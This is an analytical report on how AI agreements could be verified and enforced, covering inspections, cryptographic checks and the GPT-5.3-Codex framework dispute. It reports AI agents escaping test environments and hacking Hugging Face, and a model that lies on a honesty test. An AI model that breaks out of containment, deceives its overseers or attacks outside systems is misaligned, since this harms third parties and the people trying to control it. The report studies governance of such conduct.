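Neither figure accounts for a hidden 41st site. If the forbidden work is happening there, inspectors could visit all 40 declared data centres and learn nothing about it. If half of all cheats used a hidden site, the chance of catching a cheat would fall to 3.75% with random inspections and 25% with guided ones. Three clean guided inspections would then raise the observer's confidence from 50% to only 57%.

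An agreement can close part of this gap by letting inspectors choose any location to inspect, as the Stockholm and Vienna rules did for most of Europe. A tip about an unlisted warehouse is then as useful as one about a declared data centre, but this right does not help inspectors find a warehouse that nobody suspects.

A government that leaves its territory open to satellites and admits inspectors to places it never listed is taking visible actions that bear on undeclared activity, so the premise that visible actions concern only declared activity is too strong. The conclusion still holds in a weaker form, because these actions can limit how large a hidden project is likely to be but can't show that there isn't one. Whether that is good enough depends on what a party could do with a project small enough to stay hidden.

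### What earlier treaties provided

Some arms control treaties forbade states to make this search harder. Researchers at Uppsala University maintain a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015, which Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* They found ten clauses against interfering with national technical means and seven bans on concealment, all of them in treaties between two states. (The CFE Treaty, which had many parties, contains both kinds of clause, so the database may leave it out or classify it differently.)

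A ban on concealment is attractive in an AI agreement because concealment would itself be a breach. If an agreement forbade its parties to bury data centres or disguise their cooling equipment, an observer who found a buried data centre wouldn't have to prove what it was for. An honest party with no military reason for secrecy would lose little by obeying such a rule.

In the data, states inspected each other 95% of the time under bilateral treaties, while an international institution supplied the inspectors 47% of the time under multilateral ones. These institutions used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as states did. That doesn't prove that institutions are better at remote monitoring, because the IAEA monitors declared nuclear material in known buildings, where cameras are more useful than they would be for counting troops in a forest.

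Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an AI inspectorate that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked odd. They want unusual computing activity to trigger some inspections automatically, because states have historically failed to demand them when a great power protected the suspect. Staffing would be a problem because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while the engineers best able to recognise a forbidden training run may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

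### When monitoring reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman explain why even honest states often refuse more thorough monitoring. Arms races are expensive for both sides, so both would gain from an agreement to stop, yet they rarely reach one. A state could in principle admit so many inspectors that any cheating would be obvious at once, so fear of cheating isn't a sufficient explanation. But those inspectors would also see other things, and their government could use what they learned to attack the state or to build better weapons.

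Monitoring has to be thorough enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more from exploiting the information than from keeping the agreement. If the least monitoring that deters cheating reveals more than the monitored state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if that state has nothing forbidden to hide.

Iraq after 1991 is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and keeping Saddam alive. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly interpreted the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.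 Refusing inspectors access is weaker evidence of cheating when the site holds other secrets worth protecting.

Extending the earlier inspection example shows when this problem prevents an agreement. In that example, trust added 10 to a complier's payoff and 15 to a cheat's, hosting inspectors subtracted 4 from either payoff, and exposure subtracted 30 from the cheat's. Suppose that full access would certainly expose a cheat but would also leak secrets, and that partial access reduces both effects proportionally.

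| Value of the secrets lost with full access | Most access a complier would accept | Access a cheat would refuse | Does any level separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | Above 28% | Yes, between 28% and 60% |
| 60 | 10% | Above 12% | No |

Frontier AI may be closer to the second row, for three reasons. The most obvious is that stealing a model's weights gives the thief the model itself, while a stolen missile design still has to be built. Second, training methods are harder to keep secret, because a verifier who re-runs a training job needs the code. Third, if the estimate of sixfold yearly gains is right, learning those methods could help a rival that is a year behind as much as having six times as many chips.

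Disclosing the locations of data centres mainly worries governments. Inspectors need a list of sites to check, but an enemy could use the same list to choose targets. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces that depend on AI to resist sharing it. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that the difficulty also depends on what else is in the building. A commercial data centre may hold customers' data, several companies' models and perhaps military work. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive sites so that they could admit inspectors later.

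Coe and Vaynman rely on a few historical cases, and real security risks are difficult to distinguish from ones that officials merely claimed. For example, in their account of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF), the Soviet leadership dropped its long-standing opposition to inspections partly because it decided that its generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence. An AI company that cites trade secrets may likewise be protecting itself from embarrassment. An outsider can test the company's claim by offering a check that reveals less, which a company worried only about its secrets should be more willing to accept.

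### Checking a claim without seeing the secrets

The INF treaty relied on a check of this kind. The United States wanted to know whether a Soviet factory at Votkinsk was still producing a banned missile, but the factory also made missiles that the treaty allowed. American negotiators proposed a sensor that could identify the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. About thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for thirteen years and watched what left the gate.

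Harack and colleagues outline an equivalent for AI. It relies on cryptographic commitments, which are digital fingerprints like those used in compute accounting. It would work roughly like this:

1. Devices in the developer's data centre produce a commitment for each model, dataset and piece of code that the chips use. The verifier keeps the commitments.
2. The developer later sends the files, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
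3. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments, so the developer can't substitute cleaner ones.
4. They run the agreed tests, for example to see whether a model has a forbidden ability.
5. Only the results leave the building.

The devices could be the confidential-computing features already in some leading AI chips, which hide data in use even from the machine's operator, or new hardware that records traffic on the data centre's network.

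The idea has supporters in both countries. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened, without revealing a model's weights or data. That is true of simple claims, but proving that an entire data centre has run nothing forbidden for a year is a much larger task, because somebody also has to ensure that the devices are genuine and that no chips bypass them.

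Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 what states could verify then, and what they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
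| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The change from "no" to "yes" for data centres is the most important judgement in the table. Harack and colleagues reached it under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid gains in efficiency and training spread across many small sites. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. Harack and colleagues cite them among earlier researchers who thought AI verification politically infeasible, and reply that those researchers hadn't considered privacy-preserving techniques.

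The reply is reasonable, but the forecast depends on governments doing the work. Harack and colleagues leave open how difficult and expensive the network devices would be, and whether confidential computing could withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Baker and colleagues had similar doubts about the hardware, but Miles Brundage is an author of both reports, so they aren't fully independent.

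Work on verification tools was still at an early stage in 2026. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a group building such tools, asks companies and governments which claims they most want to check. One candidate is the claim that the model a company is running for internal research is the same one that passed certain tests. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

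In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which organises talks between Chinese and Western scientists, published a joint paper by researchers from both sides. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses three complementary approaches to verification. Broadly, an agreement could rely on people who examine what a developer does (oversight-based), on mathematical evidence that a claim is true (proof-based), or on controls in the chips and data centres (infrastructure-based). Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and they call for more research and testing before the two countries settle on practical arrangements.

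All of these techniques work better for declared sites than for hidden ones, because nobody can install a verification device in a building they don't know about. They could still help indirectly. At present, an honest government has a legitimate reason to leave a data centre off its list, because listing it might let inspectors see the weights or the military work inside. If inspectors could check the site without learning about either, that reason would be much weaker, and observers who discovered an unlisted data centre could treat it as stronger evidence of cheating.

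## Deciding that an agreement has been broken

Inspectors who find an unlisted data centre have not yet shown that its owner broke an agreement. The owner may reply that a clerk forgot to list the site, or that the rule covers only sites used for training. Somebody then has to decide what happened, whether the rule forbade it, and what to do about it.

A party may breach a rule deliberately, by honest error, or because it was unable to do what it promised. It may instead have circumvented the rule, or the two sides may agree on what happened but not on whether the rule forbade it. If a company releases a model without a safety report that a rule seems to require, outsiders may be unable to tell which of these happened.

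| Explanation | What happened inside the company | Evidence for it | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate breach | Managers knew the report was due and released the model anyway | Written warnings that managers overruled | A penalty |
| Honest error | Somebody overlooked the deadline | The report appears within days of a complaint | A reminder, then a penalty if it keeps happening |
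| Inability | Nobody knew how to run the required tests | A request for help or more time before the release | Help, or an order to wait until the tests exist |
| Circumvention | Lawyers called the release a preview, which the rule exempts | The label changed and nothing else did | A better rule |
| Dispute over meaning | The company thought the rule didn't apply | A record of that reading from before it mattered | A ruling by somebody neutral |

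More than one explanation can be true at once. Inability excuses some failures better than others. A small country may lack the staff to file its annual data, but a company that can't yet run a required test can usually postpone its release.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The model's safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), gave it this rating as a precaution, which OpenAI had never done before. OpenAI wasn't certain the model deserved it, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests, and it completed 80% of the attacks on simulated networks, up from 53%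 for its predecessor.

A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the risk and the required safeguards for each rating. For a High rating in cybersecurity, the required safeguards include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. These protect against a model that acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their work. The safeguards entry has no further condition, but the risk column mentions a model escaping OpenAI's controls only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

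OpenAI didn't claim to have met the standard. It reviewed the model's activity inside the company only afterwards, and it conceded in the system card that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use. It also noted that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but it also had no robust test for it.

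Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53, which has made such frameworks binding since January. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that substitute tests and its own experts had found no long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous.

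The critics' reading is better, though not by as much as they suggest. The only column that lists requirements for OpenAI has no condition about autonomy. A second table requires a misalignment report for models rated High in any category, but the requirement is in a row headed "Long-range Autonomy", so either side can cite it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from before the dispute, concluded that a High cybersecurity rating would "probably" trigger the safeguards for large internal deployments. It could not have been written to support either side over GPT-5.3-Codex, so the "probably" is decent evidence that the wording was unclear.

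The two readings differ mainly in who has to prove what. The framework lets OpenAI argue in a misalignment report that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. On the critics' reading, OpenAI could therefore have relied on the model's lack of autonomy, but only by showing it. On OpenAI's reading, it owed no report unless somebody showed that the model was autonomous. OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed the model had High hacking ability because it couldn't rule that out, but it assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it couldn't measure such autonomy well.

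The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested improved "long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI had time to clarify its wording. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported eight weeks before the release that the company was already planning as though every new model could reach High. But OpenAI published the awkward note itself. A company trying to deceive people could have left it out, and its critics would have had much less evidence.

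Whether OpenAI acted in good faith depends largely on when the narrower reading first appeared, which outsiders don't know. If its safety advisers had written that reading down in 2025, this was an honest dispute over meaning, and the lack of a test made it worse. If the reading first appeared after the model's scores came in, OpenAI probably looked for an ambiguity because it needed one by then.

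### Wording that would have settled it

Any of three clearer rules would have decided the case. (The wording is hypothetical, and the verdicts assume that at least 100 employees were using the model.)

| Rule | Verdict on the same conduct |
|---|---|
| A model treated as High in cybersecurity needs an approved misalignment report before 100 employees use it, whatever its autonomy | Breach |
| It needs the report only if it has long-range autonomy, which OpenAI will assume until a robust published test shows otherwise | Breach, because no such test existed |
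| It needs the report only if OpenAI's safety advisers find that it has long-range autonomy | Compliance |

The third rule is as clear as the others, but outsiders could hardly use it because OpenAI's advisers would decide whether it applied. The first rule replaces "large-scale" with a number and removes the argument about autonomy.

Suppose that 10% of developers who mean to follow their frameworks, and 30% of those who don't, would at some point release a model like this and plead ambiguity. Seeing a developer do so should lower an observer's confidence that it means to follow its framework from 50% to 25%. Under the first rule, well-meaning developers would do this only by mistake. If 1% of them did, compared with 20% of the others, the observer's confidence should fall from 50% to about 5%.

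### What California did

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week after the accusation, he said his office was still building a programme to hold AI companies to account (Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026)). The office had acted within weeks against Elon Musk's xAI over sexualised images, a harm anyone could see. It doesn't seem to have taken public action over GPT-5.3-Codex since.

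In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, argued that a model able to do that clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). This is a much stronger charge than the one in February, because even OpenAI's own reading of its framework would now require the safeguards. OpenAI could still argue that a test isn't a "large-scale internal deployment". Johnston conceded that the framework's highest rating, "Critical", might not apply, since its definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the agents may not have exploited the most severe kind. OpenAI itself later rated a model "Critical".

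This time the authorities acted. In August, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird's office issued a letter from several states criticising OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment really was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). By the end of September, California Attorney General Bonta had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

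The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the Hugging Face attack, and its caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead of SB 53, so the suit doesn't test the February accusation. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight, but in the weeks before the attack "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The state leaves open whether this was deliberate or an error. OpenAI's internal messages from those weeks would probably show which it was.

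California has another source of leverage over OpenAI. When the company restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from it, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that tracks the restructuring. One requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security.

### Help or punishment

Abram and Antonia Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, would probably see the February dispute as typical, since they blame most lapses on ambiguity, limited capacity and the time change takes. They argue that governments rarely impose sanctions because sanctions are expensive and often look illegitimate, and that it is usually better to clarify the rule, ask the party to explain itself, settle the dispute and help those who can't comply. An agreement can survive some violations as long as overall compliance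 stays acceptable to its parties.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom reply that this works mainly for agreements that require little of their parties, and that demanding agreements need the threat of punishment. The two views lead to different predictions, so observers can in principle test them.

If ambiguity and incapacity cause most lapses, lapses should become rarer once someone clarifies the rule or provides help, even without a penalty. They should also be about as common for light duties as for burdensome ones, and honest parties should sometimes settle on an interpretation that hurts them. If lack of enforcement causes most lapses, they should cluster where compliance is most burdensome, clarification alone should change little, and conduct should improve when penalties rise.

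*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article based on The Midas Project's monitoring, describes cases that mostly fit the second pattern. In two of them, a company interpreted its commitments in a way that let it release its product. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying the limit wasn't meant for coding models. When Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think mode in February 2026, it said that its safety tests of an older model still applied.

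A watchdog looks for disputes, and there is none to record when a company reads a rule strictly and delays a release. OpenAI has also made judgements against its own interests. It rated GPT-5.3-Codex High without being sure, and in August it paused work on Astra because of preliminary results. The watchdog's cases therefore support the enforcement view only modestly. A better test would compare how the same companies behave before and after a regulator clarifies a rule, and again after the first large fine, but neither event has happened yet.

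In *After Detection—What?* (1961), the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that detection deters a government from cheating only if that government expects to end up worse off, which depends on other governments' will to respond as much as on their monitoring instruments. The violator can dispute the evidence, and its victims may prefer not to act because acting is expensive and would mean admitting that their policy had failed. In March 1935, for example, Germany openly announced that it was rearming in violation of the Treaty of Versailles. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a navy 35% the size of Britain's.

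Iklé's question matters whichever side is right about the causes of violations. Someone has to respond either way, by correcting a company that misread a rule in good faith or punishing one that cheated.

### Who decides, and what can follow

| Arrangement | Who decides | What can follow | How a violator might escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A court, if the Attorney General sues | Up to $1 million per violation | Plead ambiguity, or publish a thinner framework |
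| EU AI Act | The European Commission, with an appeal to the EU's courts | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, or limits on selling the model | Argue that the conduct was exempt research |
| Voluntary pledge | Nobody with authority over the pledge itself | Bad publicity, or a case for deceiving the public | Promise little, or rewrite the promise |
| US–China incident channel | Each government for itself | Protests, an end to the talks, or trade measures | Deny that the incident was serious enough to report |

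The EU's maximum fine is far larger than California's. If holding back Mythos cost Anthropic about $500 million over nine weeks, as estimated earlier, each week cost it roughly $55 million. A developer losing sales at that rate would lose more by waiting just over three hours than by paying California's maximum fine for one violation. On annual sales of $30 billion, the EU's maximum would be $900 million, about what the developer would lose by waiting 16 weeks. A fine that large could change a company's decision if the company thought the Commission was likely to impose it.

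A binding law can also lead companies to promise less. Gallagher reports that Anthropic met SB 53 with a separate compliance document that is much thinner than its main safety policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows this document, but would learn little from that finding.

A company that advertises a voluntary safety pledge and ignores it may be deceiving its customers, which American regulators can punish without a law specific to AI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices in this way. At the start of October, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* noted reports that the FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate. Later that month the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI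 and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). It doesn't appear to have accused either company of breaking the law.

The European inquiry is at a similar stage. In October, the Commission asked both companies for details of the summer's hacks, including whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission replied that it had so far only requested information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

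This dispute, too, is partly about what the rules mean. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers that (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Unlike in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an authority has taken up the question and can make a decision that binds the companies, subject to appeal. Even a decision that the Act doesn't apply would be useful, because legislators would know what to fix.

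No one has the authority to decide whether the United States or China has broken an AI agreement between them. If China concluded that the United States had concealed an incident, the United States could deny it, and the two governments have no agreed way to settle the dispute.

California may eventually get more neutral evaluators. Its legislature has passed SB 813, which would have the state certify independent organisations to test frontier models by January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Such work now depends on the companies' help. For example, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

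### How a weak response spoils other evidence

In the inspection example from earlier, a cheat refuses inspectors because its expected loss of 19 (4 for hosting them and 15 for the risk of exposure) exceeds the 15 it gains from being trusted. This assumes that exposure always has consequences. If others act on only half the breaches they discover, the expected loss falls to 11.5 and the cheat lets the inspectors in. For the cheat to keep refusing, consequences have to follow at least about 73% of the time. Delaying a certain punishment until the cheat cares only half as much about it has the same effect as punishing half the time.

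Once cheats start accepting inspections, observers learn less from them, even though the inspectors are as skilled as before. As long as cheats refuse inspection, a party that accepts is almost certainly honest. When cheats accept too, observers learn nothing from acceptance, and a clean result raises their confidence that the party is honest only from 50% to 67%.

Much other evidence weakens in the same way. A company's release report, its compute log and its willingness to let evaluators comment on redactions all count in its favor because a cheat would fear exposure. If companies see that exposure leads only to a year of correspondence and a $1 million fine, a cheat can do all three without much fear. A deposit is somewhat stronger evidence because a third party already holds the money, though somebody still has to rule that a breach occurred.

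Punishing every doubtful case would cause a different kind of harm. If California had fined OpenAI based on the note in its system card, the next developer would probably have left a similar note out of its own. Honest parties may also refuse to sign if they expect penalties for misreading a vague rule.

A quick ruling without a penalty would avoid most of this. A public body could require an explanation within days (the Vienna procedure allowed 48 hours) and announce within weeks which reading applies from then on. The first disputed act would do the company little harm, but a repeat would be very strong evidence against it. If anyone with authority had ruled on OpenAI's framework in March 2026, the company could not have used the same ambiguity as a defense again in July.
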